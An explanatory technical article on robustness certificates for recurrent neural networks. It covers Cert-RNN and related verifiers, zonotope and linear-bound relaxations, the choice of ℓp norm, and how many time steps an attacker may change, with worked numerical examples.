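# Certified robustness for recurrent neural networks: more norms, more architectures, and training with the bounds

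## What a certificate for a recurrent network proves, and where the work stood in 2021

A robustness certificate for a recurrent neural network is a mathematical proof that no change to a particular input, within a stated limit, can alter the network's prediction. Recurrent networks process sequential data, such as speech, text or handwriting recorded stroke by stroke. Like other neural networks, they can switch to a wrong answer after a change to the input too small for a person to notice. An input changed in this way is called an adversarial example. Testing can find adversarial examples, but only a proof can show that none exist within the limit.

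In their 2021 paper *Cert-RNN*, Du, Ji and colleagues gave a method for computing these proofs for the two best-known kinds of recurrent network. They also proposed extending it to other measures of the size of a change, other recurrent architectures, and training, where the same calculation could help produce a network with guarantees.

### The vanilla cell, the LSTM and the GRU

A recurrent network takes its input one frame at a time. A frame is the input at one time step, such as a word's embedding (the vector that represents it), a slice of an image, or a short stretch of sound. The network also keeps a vector called the hidden state. At each step, it computes a new state from the old one and the current frame, using the same weights every time. After the last frame, a final layer turns the state into one score per label, called a logit, and the network predicts the label with the highest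 score.

The simplest version, the vanilla RNN, has the update

$$h_t=\tanh(W_h h_{t-1}+W_x x_t+b_h),\qquad y=W_y h_T+b_y,$$

where $x_t$ is the frame at step $t$, $h_t$ the hidden state, $T$ the number of frames and $y$ the vector of scores. Training sets the matrices $W$ and the vectors $b$. The function tanh squashes each number into the range from −1 to 1.

A vanilla cell overwrites its state at every step, which makes it hard to train on tasks where an early frame matters much later. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, adds a separate memory $c_t$ and three gates. A gate is a vector with entries between 0 and 1 that scales another vector entry by entry:

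$$\begin{aligned} f_t&=\sigma(W_f x_t+U_f h_{t-1}+b_f), & i_t&=\sigma(W_i x_t+U_i h_{t-1}+b_i),\\ o_t&=\sigma(W_o x_t+U_o h_{t-1}+b_o), & g_t&=\tanh(W_g x_t+U_g h_{t-1}+b_g),\\ c_t&=f_t\odot c_{t-1}+i_t\odot g_t, & h_t&=o_t\odot\tanh(c_t). \end{aligned}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps numbers to values between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory to keep, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new content $g_t$ to add, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the memory to pass to the rest of the network.

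The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, dates from 2014 and manages with two gates and no separate memory:

$$\begin{aligned} z_t&=\sigma(W_z x_t+U_z h_{t-1}+b_z), & r_t&=\sigma(W_r x_t+U_r h_{t-1}+b_r),\\ \tilde h_t&=\tanh(W x_t+U(r_t\odot h_{t-1})+b), & h_t&=(1-z_t)\odot h_{t-1}+z_t\odot\tilde h_t. \end{aligned}$$

The reset gate $r_t$ controls how much of the old state enters the candidate $\tilde h_t$, and the update gate $z_t$ then blends the candidate with the old state. *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* (Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) multiplies the old state by $r_t$ before applying $U$, as above, whereas the original GRU multiplies by $r_t$ afterwards. The two versions did equally well in the paper's preliminary tests, but they are different functions, so a bound derived for one does not necessarily hold for the other.

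The hard part of proving properties of these cells is handling the products. In a vanilla RNN, the only nonlinear step is the tanh of a single number. An LSTM also multiplies a gate by a memory or by new content, and both factors depend on the input. Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019) called this coupling cross-nonlinearity. Their method, *POPQORN*, was the first to give guaranteed bounds for all three cells.

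### Certificates, radii and failed attacks

Let $X_0=(x_{0,1},\dots,x_{0,T})$ be a clean input. Its perturbation set contains every input that the attacker may produce from it. For an attacker who may change every frame by at most ε, that set is

$$S_\varepsilon(X_0)=\{(x_1,\dots,x_T):\ \|x_t-x_{0,t}\|_p\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every } t\}.$$

The ℓp norm, written $\|\cdot\|_p$, measures the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any coordinate, so an ℓ∞ limit of 0.01 lets the attacker move each number in a frame up or down by at most 0.01. In a one-frame attack, the condition applies to one chosen frame, and the other frames keep their clean values.

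A certificate is a proof that the network gives the same label to every input in the perturbation set. To obtain one, researchers usually compute a guaranteed lower bound on the predicted label's score and guaranteed upper bounds on all the other scores. If the lower bound exceeds every upper bound, no permitted change can alter the prediction. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) still uses this test.

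A certificate proves that the network's label for one input stays the same across one perturbation set, but not that the label is correct. One summary figure is the certified radius of an input, the largest ε at which a given method can certify it. The bounds change with ε in a complicated way, so no formula gives the radius directly, and both Ko and colleagues and Du and colleagues find it by binary search. The radius depends on the method as well as the network. For one vanilla RNN that reads handwritten digits in two frames, POPQORN certified an average radius of 0.0084 and Cert-RNN certified 0.0157, with the same weights.

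Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the method certifies at a fixed ε. Du and colleagues report verified accuracy, which is slightly different because they drew their 1,000 test examples only from inputs the network already classified correctly. On the two-frame network, they verified about 75% of these examples at ε = 0.01. The network's ordinary accuracy was 96.8%, so its certified accuracy at that ε is about 73%.

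Unlike a certificate, an attack tests robustness by searching the perturbation set for an input that changes the label. Finding one proves that the network is not robust at that ε, but a failed search does not prove robustness, because the set holds infinitely many inputs and the attack tried only finitely many. Du and colleagues cite a network trained to withstand changes to single characters, a defence that looked sound until a later attack with a more computationally intensive search broke it.

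The smallest change with which an attack succeeds is an upper bound on the network's true breaking point, and the certified radius is a lower bound. The gap can be large. For a vanilla RNN with four frames and 32 hidden units, Ko and colleagues certified an average ℓ∞ radius of 0.0190, while their attack needed a change of 0.2561, more than 13 times as much. With 14 frames and 64 hidden units, the figures were 0.0087 and 0.3267, a factor of almost 38. The true breaking point lies somewhere between the two bounds, but these results don't show where.

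A verifier can return a proof, a counterexample, or no answer. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the annual contest for these tools awards 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gives zero for no answer, and deducts 150 for a wrong answer.

Verification commonly returns no answer, often because of a limitation in the method rather than a weakness in the network. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) gives an invented example in which the correct label has a lower bound of 0.18 and its closest rival has an upper bound of 0.21. The ranges overlap, so there is no certificate. The paper then splits the range of one hidden unit at zero and bounds each half separately. Both halves pass, which proves the input robust.

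Exact methods, which hand the whole network to a logic or integer-programming solver, would avoid such gaps in principle. But finding the smallest successful change is NP-hard even for feed-forward networks with ReLU activations, so researchers do not expect an efficient algorithm that handles every case. Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020) noted in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* that the existing integer-programming method for recurrent networks could not handle LSTMs. Practical certificates instead use relaxations, which enclose a quantity in a simpler shape that is certain to contain it but may contain much more.

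### Boxes, zonotopes and linear bounds

The cheapest shape is the box, which gives every number in the network its own interval. With a centre $c$ and a radius $r$ for each number, a box passes through a linear layer $v\mapsto Wv+b$ by the rule

$$c'=Wc+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. An increasing function such as tanh is easier still, since one only has to apply it to both ends of the interval. Doing this for one operation after another is interval bound propagation, or IBP. Its weakness is that a box keeps no record of how two numbers vary together. If $v$ lies between −1 and 1, then $v-v$ is zero, but interval arithmetic returns the range from −2 to 2.

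A zonotope keeps that record. It writes a vector as a centre plus weighted error terms,

$$z=\alpha_0+\sum_j \alpha_j e_j,\qquad e_j\in[-1,1],$$

and two numbers that depend on the same part of the input contain the same $e_j$. Linear layers cause no loss at all. At a nonlinear function the method draws two parallel lines, one below the curve and one above it, continues along the line halfway between them, and adds a new error term to cover the gap. This is the shape that Du and colleagues chose.

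Linear bound propagation, the approach of POPQORN, ends with two linear functions of the input for each score, one that never exceeds it and one that never falls below it. For the upper side,

$$y_j\ \le\ \sum_t a_t\cdot x_t+b\ \le\ \sum_t\big(a_t\cdot x_{0,t}+\varepsilon\|a_t\|_q\big)+b,\qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1.$$

The second step replaces the input with the worst one in the perturbation set, which introduces the ℓq norm, the dual of the attacker's ℓp norm. The calculation works backward from the output to the input. At each nonlinear function, it uses an upper or lower bounding line, depending on the sign of the weight multiplying the function, and the two lines need not be parallel. Lin and Hong still start from POPQORN's formulas in 2026. α,β-CROWN, the tool that won that year's competition, also builds on linear bound propagation, and its library supports recurrent networks.

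In their talk slides, Du and colleagues order the shapes from most scalable to most precise: box, zonotope, polyhedron. This order is a fair guide for long calculations but can fail in short ones.

### A network with two hidden units

Du and colleagues illustrate their method on a vanilla RNN small enough to check by hand. It reads a single frame $(x_1,x_2)$ and starts from a hidden state of zero. Its two pre-activations (the numbers that go into tanh) and its two scores are

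$$v_1=2x_2,\quad v_2=x_1-x_2+1,\qquad y_1=\tanh(v_1),\quad y_2=\tanh(v_2)+1.$$

On the clean input (1, −1) the scores are about −0.96 and 2.00, so the network predicts the second label. The attacker may change each coordinate by up to 1, an ℓ∞ perturbation of size 1. As a zonotope the input is $x_1=1+e_1$, $x_2=-1+e_2$, and the linear layer turns this into

$$v_1=-2+2e_2\in[-4,0],\qquad v_2=3+e_1-e_2\in[1,5].$$

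Next comes tanh. Between −4 and 0 the straight line through the two ends of the curve has slope 0.2498 and lies above it. The parallel line that touches the curve from below sits 0.5370 lower. The halfway line is therefore $0.2498\,v_1-0.2685$, with an error of at most 0.2685 either way. Between 1 and 5 the curve bends in the opposite direction, and the same construction gives $0.0596\,v_2+0.7737$ with an error of at most 0.0717. Substituting the pre-activations yields

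$$\begin{aligned} y_1&=-0.7682+0.4997e_2+0.2685e_3,\\ y_2&=1.9524+0.0596e_1-0.0596e_2+0.0717e_4. \end{aligned}$$

Setting each error term to its worst value puts $y_1$ in about [−1.536, 0] and $y_2$ in about [1.762, 2.143]. (The paper's figures differ because they omit the constants −0.2685 and 0.7737.) The lowest possible second score exceeds the highest possible first score, which certifies the second label.

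The lead of 1.762 is exact. The attacker may choose the input (0, 0), where the scores are 0 and 1.762, so no method could prove a larger lead. The zonotope's ranges for the individual scores are looser. It allows $y_1$ to reach −1.536, although a tanh never goes below −1. Plain boxes give tighter ranges for both scores, [−0.999, 0] and [1.762, 2.000]. The extra bookkeeping of a zonotope helps only when later operations recombine numbers that share an error term, which happens at every further time step in a recurrent network.

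### Bounding the difference of two scores

The test so far compares the lowest value of one score with the highest value of another. Those two extremes may belong to different inputs, whereas the attacker has to settle on one. It is safer to bound the difference of the scores directly, because for the predicted label $c$ and any rival $i$,

$$\min_X\,\big(y_c(X)-y_i(X)\big)\ \ge\ \min_X y_c(X)-\max_X y_i(X).$$

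The proof takes one line: at every single input, $y_c$ is at least its own minimum and $y_i$ at most its own maximum.

The inequality also holds for the computed bounds when both sides use the same enclosures. In a zonotope, an error term with weight $\alpha$ in one score and $\beta$ in the other contributes $|\alpha-\beta|$ to the uncertainty of the difference, which is never more than the $|\alpha|+|\beta|$ from comparing the ranges separately. The same argument works for linear bounds with the dual norm of the coefficients.

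The change does not help in the two-unit network. The only shared error term, $e_2$, enters the two scores with opposite signs, so nothing cancels in their difference, and both tests give 1.762. If instead $y_1=3e$ and $y_2=1+3e$, the separate ranges are [−3, 3] and [−2, 4], which overlap heavily even though the second score is always exactly 1 higher.

PROVER, the LSTM verifier by Ryou and colleagues, certifies a prediction by bounding the differences between output scores. In their small example, the first lower bound on the difference is −0.11, which proves nothing, but a better choice of bounding planes raises it to 0.01, which is enough. Du and colleagues instead compare a separate range for each score. Their zonotope tracks shared error terms through every step of the network, but the final comparison discards them and loses precision. A reimplementation could recover that precision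 with almost no extra computation.

### Cert-RNN's scope and its proposed extensions

Cert-RNN certifies vanilla RNNs and LSTMs that classify sequences against ℓ∞ perturbations of their inputs. Du and colleagues tested it on eight vanilla RNNs and nine LSTMs that classify handwritten digits, with at most 14 frames for the RNNs and 7 for the LSTMs. They also tested one network of each kind, with 32 hidden units, on film reviews, toxic comments and malicious web addresses. Cert-RNN gave larger certified radii than POPQORN wherever they ran both, and it was many times faster on LSTMs.

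Nearly all of these results concern an attack on a single frame. The method computes a radius for each frame in turn, with the others at their clean values, and reports the smallest. A radius of 0.01 means that the prediction holds if an attacker changes any one frame by up to 0.01, but it gives no guarantee if two or more frames change together. A preliminary test allowed changes to all frames, but it covered only the vanilla RNNs for digits. The average radius fell from 0.0157 to 0.0126 for the two-frame network with 32 hidden units, and from 0.0166 to 0.0074 for a 14-frame network with 64 hidden units.

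In the text tests, the attacker alters the embedding of a word and does not have to land on the embedding of another word. Du and colleagues regard this attacker as stronger than one limited to real words. It does have more freedom, but the average certified radius for the film-review LSTM was only 0.0080 per coordinate, and a region that small may not contain any other word. Such a certificate does not show whether a synonym could change the prediction.

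The sequence length is also fixed, so a certificate for a 22-word review covers only inputs of 22 words. Xie and Alanwar list Cert-RNN among the verifiers that need more computation for longer inputs.

In their discussion of limitations, Du and colleagues propose several ways forward. They observe that an ℓ∞ certificate already covers every other ℓp norm at the same ε, because a change is never larger in ℓ∞ than in another ℓp norm. This is correct, but a direct calculation for the other norm might give a larger radius. The architectures they name are GRUs and recurrent networks with attention, a mechanism that lets a network weigh all the frames against one another. According to the slides, the method is "directly applicable" to GRUs, but attention would need new relaxations.

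Du and colleagues leave open whether useful bounds are possible for sequence-to-sequence models such as translation systems. One difficulty is deciding what counts as a mistake when the output is a whole sentence, which is why Ko and colleagues had restricted POPQORN to classifiers. Another proposal is to certify networks against word substitution, where an attacker may replace each word only with words from a list. The slides cite five earlier papers on this, the first from 2019.

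Some of the programme therefore had precedents by 2021. POPQORN had formulas for the GRU and for every ℓp norm with p of at least 1. Du and colleagues write that it cannot handle changes to every frame, but its formulas allow them and its first experiment reports radii for them. PROVER had certified speech classifiers against ℓ∞ changes to the sound signal itself, including the processing before the LSTM, and Ryou and colleagues expected it to be easy to extend to GRUs. In 2025, *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* still described robustness verification as less studied for recurrent networks than for feed-forward ones.

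Besides new norms and architectures, the introduction to *Cert-RNN* proposes using the bounds in robust training to obtain a provable defence. Training would adjust the weights until the correct class scored highest even in the worst case, whereas ordinary training does not use the bounds. Du and colleagues had already run a first trial of this on the three text datasets, with vanilla RNNs only.

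## Choosing the norm and how many time steps the attacker may change

Cert-RNN's certificates assume an attacker who can change each coordinate of a frame by up to ε, and nearly all of them allow changes to only one frame. Neither restriction suits every use. If the overall size of a change matters, the ℓ2 norm (straight-line length) or the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates) is more suitable. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023) note in *RNN-Guard* that most practical attacks on text change several words, changing more until the prediction flips.

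### What an ℓ∞ certificate guarantees in other norms

For $p<r$, every vector δ with $d$ coordinates satisfies

$$\|\delta\|_r\ \le\ \|\delta\|_p\ \le\ d^{\,1/p-1/r}\,\|\delta\|_r .$$

Setting $r=\infty$ in the left-hand inequality shows that an ℓ∞ certificate also covers every other ℓp norm at the same ε, as Du and colleagues argue.

The right-hand inequality limits how much this argument can underestimate the radius. If the nearest adversarial example lies at ℓ∞ distance $r_\infty$, its ℓ2 distance is at most $\sqrt d\,r_\infty$, so the network's true ℓ2 radius lies between $r_\infty$ and $\sqrt d\,r_\infty$. For ℓ1 the upper end is $d\,r_\infty$. The word embeddings in Cert-RNN's film-review tests have 100 coordinates, so the argument can underestimate the radius by a factor of up to 10 in ℓ2 and 100 in ℓ1. For example, a change of ℓ2 length 0.01, spread evenly over 100 coordinates, moves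 each of them by only 0.001, while the ℓ∞ box of radius 0.01 contains changes of ℓ2 length up to 0.1.

Where a network falls in this range depends on how evenly it weights the input coordinates. Suppose the predicted label's margin over its nearest rival is a linear function of the input, with value $m$ at the clean input and coefficients $a$. The exact radii are then $m/\|a\|_1$ for ℓ∞ and $m/\|a\|_2$ for ℓ2. The ℓ2 radius is ten times the ℓ∞ radius if there are 100 equal coefficients. The two radii are equal if only one coefficient is nonzero, and the ℓ∞ certificate then already gives the exact ℓ2 radius.

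Ko and colleagues computed certified radii directly in all three norms for twelve networks that read handwritten digits, allowing the attacker to change every frame. These are the averages for the six networks with 32 hidden units. Each image has 784 pixels, so an image cut into four frames has 196 pixels per frame.

| Network | Pixels per frame | ℓ∞ radius | ℓ2 radius | ℓ1 radius | ℓ2 ÷ ℓ∞ | √d |
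|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla RNN, 4 frames | 196 | 0.0190 | 0.2026 | 1.0551 | 10.7 | 14.0 |
| Vanilla RNN, 7 frames | 112 | 0.0131 | 0.1045 | 0.4492 | 8.0 | 10.6 |
| Vanilla RNN, 14 frames | 56 | 0.0083 | 0.0493 | 0.1459 | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| LSTM, 4 frames | 196 | 0.0202 | 0.2321 | 1.1913 | 11.5 | 14.0 |
| LSTM, 7 frames | 112 | 0.0165 | 0.1400 | 0.5680 | 8.5 | 10.6 |
| LSTM, 14 frames | 56 | 0.0099 | 0.0593 | 0.1805 | 6.0 | 7.5 |

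Across all twelve networks, the average ℓ2 radius is 75% to 83% of the maximum that the ℓ∞ radius allows. Deriving an ℓ2 guarantee from the ℓ∞ certificate would therefore lose most of the ℓ2 radius. Converting from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ also gives a smaller radius than calculating it directly. For the first network, dividing the ℓ2 radius of 0.2026 by 14 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of 0.0145, compared with 0.0190 from the direct calculation.

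The three norms measure size on different scales, so the larger numbers in the ℓ2 and ℓ1 columns don't mean that the networks resist those attackers better. A more useful comparison is between each certified radius and the smallest successful attack in the same norm. For the four-frame vanilla network, that attack is 13 times the certified radius in ℓ∞, 6.8 times in ℓ2 and 4.9 times in ℓ1. The ratios for the 14-frame networks are larger but follow the same order. The ratios may be smaller in ℓ2 and ℓ1 because the bounds are tighter or because the attack is better in those norms, and these figures don't show which.

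When the ℓ∞ certificate fails, Du and colleagues suggest checking whether the adversarial region lies within the smaller ℓp ball, and declaring the network safe for that norm if it does not. As stated, this check is not enough, because a failed certificate does not locate an adversarial region. The relaxation may be too loose. One could cut the ℓ∞ box into pieces and certify each one, but every uncertified piece would then have to miss the ℓp ball entirely. Checking that no such piece lies within the ball would not rule out partial overlap. Halving each of 100 coordinates once also produces $2^{100}$ pieces. It is far easier to compute the bound for the intended norm from the start.

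One reason to prefer ℓ2 for word embeddings is that their individual coordinates usually have no meaning. Rotating all the embeddings and applying the opposite rotation to the network's input weights leaves its predictions and ℓ2 radii unchanged. The ℓ∞ radii can change, because a rotated box is no longer aligned with the coordinate axes. An ℓ∞ radius in embedding space therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of axes. This is not true of pixels, where each coordinate is a physical brightness. Ko and colleagues used ℓ2 when they certified single words in a question classifier.

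### The worst change under a linear bound

The direct calculation is the dual-norm step in POPQORN's bounds, and it rests on one fact about linear functions. Suppose a relaxation has shown that the network's lead is at least $m+a\cdot\delta$ for every permitted change δ to a frame. The attacker wants to make $a\cdot\delta$ as negative as possible, and Hölder's inequality limits how far this can go:

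$$|a\cdot\delta|\le\|a\|_q\,\|\delta\|_p,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \min_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} a\cdot\delta=-\varepsilon\,\|a\|_q,\qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1 .$$

The minimum is exact because an attacker can always reach it. Under ℓ∞, the attacker moves every coordinate by ε against the sign of its coefficient, which lowers the value by ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients. Under ℓ2, the best change points in the opposite direction to $a$ and lowers the value by ε times the length of $a$. Under ℓ1, the attacker uses the whole budget on the coordinate whose coefficient is largest in absolute value. The dual norms of ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 are ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

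The two-unit network from Cert-RNN shows the effect. Its second pre-activation is $v_2=x_1-x_2+1$, which equals 3 at the clean input. The dual norm of its coefficient vector is 2 for an ℓ∞ attacker, $\sqrt2$ for ℓ2 and 1 for ℓ1. With ε = 1, $v_2$ therefore lies in [1, 5] for ℓ∞, [1.586, 4.414] for ℓ2 and [2, 4] for ℓ1. The first pre-activation, $v_1=2x_2$, depends only on $x_2$, so its range is [−4, 0] in all three cases.

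A smaller range for $v_2$ raises the lowest possible second score. Comparing the ranges of the two scores, as Cert-RNN does, gives a guaranteed lead of 1.762 under ℓ∞, 1.920 under ℓ2 and 1.964 under ℓ1. The ℓ1 figure is exact because the input (1, 0) reaches it.

In a deeper or longer network, the norm is used more than once. POPQORN needs a range for every pre-activation before it can compute the bounding lines, and it gets each range by the same backward calculation that it uses for the final scores. Changing the norm therefore changes the slopes and offsets of all the earlier lines as well as the last step. Using lines computed for the ℓ∞ box and switching to the ℓ2 dual norm only at the end would still give a valid bound as long as the ℓ2 ball lay inside that box, but the bound would be looser than necessary. At the larger ℓ2 radii in the table, the ball extends outside the certified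 box, so the old lines might not hold.

### Zonotopes for ℓ1 and ℓ2 attackers

Cert-RNN cannot use the dual norm as directly, because its zonotopes cannot represent an ℓ2 ball. Their error terms vary independently, which gives flat-sided shapes such as boxes. Surrounding the ball with a box would bring back the loss from converting norms.

Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, extended the zonotope to ℓ1 and ℓ2 attackers. Their multi-norm zonotope keeps a group of error terms under a joint limit, alongside the ordinary independent ones:

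$$z=\alpha_0+\sum_i\alpha_i\,\varphi_i+\sum_j\beta_j\,e_j,\qquad \|\varphi\|_p\le1,\quad e_j\in[-1,1].$$

The φ terms describe the attacker's change to the input, and the $e$ terms hold the errors that relaxations add later. A linear layer transforms all the coefficients exactly, as before. The range of a single number with coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ is

$$\alpha_0\ \pm\ \big(\|\alpha\|_q+\|\beta\|_1\big).$$

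In the two-unit network, the pre-activations become $v_1=-2+2\varphi_2$ and $v_2=3+\varphi_1-\varphi_2$, where $(\varphi_1,\varphi_2)$ has ℓ2 length at most 1. The range of $v_2$ is now [1.586, 4.414]. Applying Cert-RNN's tanh construction to this shorter range gives a slope of 0.0284 and an error of at most 0.0206 either way, less than a third of the 0.0717 under ℓ∞. The scores are

$$\begin{aligned} y_1&=-0.7682+0.4997\varphi_2+0.2685e_3,\\ y_2&=1.9802+0.0284\varphi_1-0.0284\varphi_2+0.0206e_4 . \end{aligned}$$

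Comparing the separate ranges of the two scores again guarantees a lead of 1.920, but bounding the difference $y_2-y_1$ directly guarantees 1.930. The direct bound is better here because no point of the ℓ2 ball is worst for both scores. An attacker who pushes $x_2$ up to 0 has used the whole budget and cannot also lower $x_1$. Under ℓ∞, one corner of the box was worst for both scores, so the direct bound gave no improvement. The true smallest lead is about 1.963, and the remaining gap comes entirely from the two tanh relaxations.

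Bonaert and colleagues built this for transformers, which process a whole sequence with attention, so they had to add rules for attention's softmax function and products of variables. Their certified radii were on average 28 times those of the best earlier method. That figure is for the whole method on a different architecture, so it doesn't predict the gain for LSTMs. But the input representation carries over to LSTMs, because Cert-RNN's relaxations for tanh and gate products require only the range of each factor, which the mixed formula above gives.

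### Guarantees for several norms together

A user may not know which norm will bound an attacker's changes. The simplest answer is to compute two certificates, such as one for an ℓ1 ball and one for an ℓ∞ ball, and accept the input only if both succeed. This covers every change in either ball, but may miss changes that lie between the two balls and inside neither.

If a 100-dimensional input has a certified ℓ∞ radius of 0.01 and a certified ℓ1 radius of 0.1, each certificate alone guarantees an ℓ2 radius of 0.01. Together they guarantee 0.0135, because the shortest change outside both balls moves one coordinate by just over 0.01 and spreads a total of about 0.09 evenly over the other 99.

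Croce and Hein (2020), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial ℓp-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, get much more out of the same pair of balls by taking their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains both. If $\varepsilon_1/\varepsilon_\infty$ is a whole number $k$ between 1 and $d$, the hull contains an ℓp ball of radius

$$\varepsilon_p=\varepsilon_1\,k^{-1/q}.$$

For the radii above, $k=10$ and the ℓ2 radius is $0.1/\sqrt{10}\approx0.032$, more than three times what either certificate gives alone.

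A linear function reaches its minimum over the hull at a point in one of the two original balls. If its coefficients are $a$, an attacker restricted to the hull can lower it by at most $\max(\varepsilon_1\|a\|_\infty,\ \varepsilon_\infty\|a\|_1)$. A linear lead that stays positive on both balls therefore stays positive on the whole hull, but a nonlinear one may be positive on both balls and negative between them. Croce and Hein worked with ReLU networks, which are exactly linear within each of many regions. LSTMs and GRUs have no such regions, so certifying both balls does not certify the hull. A valid method for them would calculate every intermediate range over the hull, using the maximum above in place of a single dual norm. This would add little computation, since both norms come from the same coefficients.

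Training for several norms at once is more recent and has concentrated on images. *Towards Universal Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) trains image classifiers for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ certificates together, because a network trained for one can do badly on the other. Recurrent networks complicate this because the perturbation budget has to be divided across time steps as well as coordinates.

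### How many frames the attacker may change

A linear bound lets us compute the damage from each frame separately. Let the lead be at least $m+\sum_t a_t\cdot\delta_t$, where $\delta_t$ is the change to frame $t$, and let $n_t=\|a_t\|_q$ be the dual norm of that frame's coefficients. An attacker with budget ε for frame $t$ can reduce the bound by at most $\varepsilon n_t$. The total reduction depends only on which frames the attacker may change and how the budget applies to them. For example, suppose four frames have dual norms 3, 2, 1 and 1, and ε = 0.1.

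| What the attacker may change | Loss | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Any one frame, by ε | ε times the largest $n_t$ | 0.3 |
| Any $k$ frames, each by ε | ε times the sum of the $k$ largest $n_t$ | 0.5 for $k=2$ |
| All frames, each by ε | ε times the sum of all $n_t$ | 0.7 |
| All frames, sharing an ℓ2 budget of ε | $\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_t n_t^2}$ | 0.387 |

If the clean lead is 0.4, this bound certifies the input against the one-frame attacker and the shared-budget attacker, but not against the other two.

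The rule for $k$ frames finds the worst group of three words in a 22-word review by sorting 22 numbers, instead of checking all 1,540 groups. For the shared budget, the attacker does best by giving each frame a share in proportion to its dual norm. Here the shares are about 0.077, 0.052, 0.026 and 0.026, and their squares add up to $0.1^2$.

How to read a published radius depends on whether the budget applies to each frame or is shared across frames. Ko and colleagues limit each frame to ε and remark that the overall distortion allowed for an input with $m$ frames is $m^{1/p}\varepsilon$. For the four-frame vanilla network, whose ℓ2 radius is 0.2026 per frame, this comes to 0.405, the length of the largest change in the perturbation set. The certificate does not cover every change of that length, because changing one frame by 0.405 would exceed the per-frame limit. The largest shared ℓ2 budget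 it covers is still 0.2026.

All of these formulas assume that the linear bound holds for every change the attacker may make. A verifier computes each bounding line for a particular range of a pre-activation, and the line can cross the curve outside that range. In the two-unit example, the lower line for tanh on [1, 5] is $0.0596v+0.7020$. At $v=0$ this line equals 0.7020, but tanh(0) is 0, so the line is no longer a lower bound. If changing one frame keeps a pre-activation between 1 and 5 but changing two frames can push it down to 0, the one-frame lines are not valid bounds for the two-frame attacker. For the same reason, computing a one-frame certificate for each frame and adding up the losses does not certify robustness to changes in several frames.

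One correct method computes ranges for all frames changing together, which cover every smaller group, and applies the $k$-frame rule only at the end. Another correct method applies the rule to every pre-activation along the way, using the worst $k$ frames for each one separately. This gives tighter ranges for the same kind of calculation. The tightest correct method certifies each group of $k$ frames separately and reports the worst result, as Cert-RNN does for $k=1$, but the number of groups grows quickly.

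In a zonotope, each error term from the input belongs to a particular frame, so the verifier can add up the absolute values of their coefficients within each frame and keep the $k$ largest sums. The error terms that relaxations add don't belong to any single frame, so the verifier must count them all in full.

Running the one-frame calculation at each position also shows which positions have the smallest radii, and both Ko and colleagues and Du and colleagues use this to find the most important words. In a toxic comment beginning "this is a stupid idea", Cert-RNN gives "stupid" the smallest radius, 0.0178, but "this" gets nearly the same, 0.0183, while the last word of the comment, "page", gets 0.0564. Ko and colleagues also find that later points tolerate larger changes in digits recorded as pen strokes, and they attribute this to late points having less influence on the overall shape. That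 may be part of the reason, but a change to an early frame also passes through more relaxed steps before it reaches the output, and each step can loosen the bound. A small radius for an early word may therefore reflect a loose bound as much as the word's importance.

### One frame and all frames

Zhang and colleagues prove that the all-frame guarantee is stronger than the single-frame one. Let $S_1$ be the set of inputs that differ from the clean one in at most one frame, by at most ε, and let $S_2$ be the set in which every frame may differ by up to ε. $S_2$ contains $S_1$ because frames may also stay unchanged, so a network that gives the same label throughout $S_2$ also does so throughout $S_1$. With at least two frames, $S_2$ is strictly larger because it includes inputs with several changed frames.

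For the converse, Zhang and colleagues observe only that one-frame robustness leaves the remaining inputs in $S_2$ unsettled. A small vanilla RNN provides an actual counterexample. Let it read two frames of one number each, with

$$h_t=\tanh(h_{t-1}+x_t),\qquad y_1=0.85,\qquad y_2=h_2,$$

and let both clean frames be 0. The state stays at 0, so the network predicts the first label. With ε = 1, changing only the first frame can raise $y_2$ to at most 0.642, and changing only the second can raise it to at most 0.762. Neither is enough. Changing both frames to 1 gives 0.943, and the prediction flips.

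The larger set also makes the relaxations looser. Zhang and colleagues compare tanh on the ranges [0, 1] and [0, 2]. The gap between two parallel bounding lines is 0.082 on the first range and 0.283 on the second, so doubling the range more than triples the error. An all-frame certificate can fail because the network is vulnerable to combined changes, or just because the wider ranges produce looser bounds. *RNN-Guard* claims to be the first certified defence focused on all-frame attacks, with ℓ∞ changes to every embedding. POPQORN's formula had already summed the dual norms over all frames four years earlier, so RNN-Guard's contribution lies more in tightening the bounds and training with them than in the choice of perturbation set.

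Cert-RNN's preliminary all-frame test gives some idea of how much the certified radius shrinks when the attacker may change every frame. With a fixed linear bound, the one-frame radius divided by the all-frame radius equals the sum of the dual norms divided by the largest of them. This ratio would be 1 if only one frame mattered and 14 if 14 frames mattered equally. The ratios of the average radii are 2.1 and 2.2 for the two 14-frame networks, and 1.06 for the seven-frame network with 64 hidden units. If treating the linear bound as fixed is roughly right, the bound at the certified radius depends mainly on one or two frames. This is only an approximation, because the relaxations change with ε.

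The inclusion theorem also points to a probable error in that test. For the seven-frame network with 32 hidden units, Du and colleagues report an average radius of 0.0037 when one frame may change and 0.0044 when all of them may. An attacker who may change every frame is strictly stronger, so on the same inputs the true radius cannot be larger. The entry for the four-frame network with 32 hidden units also looks wrong, since its mean, standard deviation and running time are all 0.0044. The remaining six entries are consistent with the theorem.

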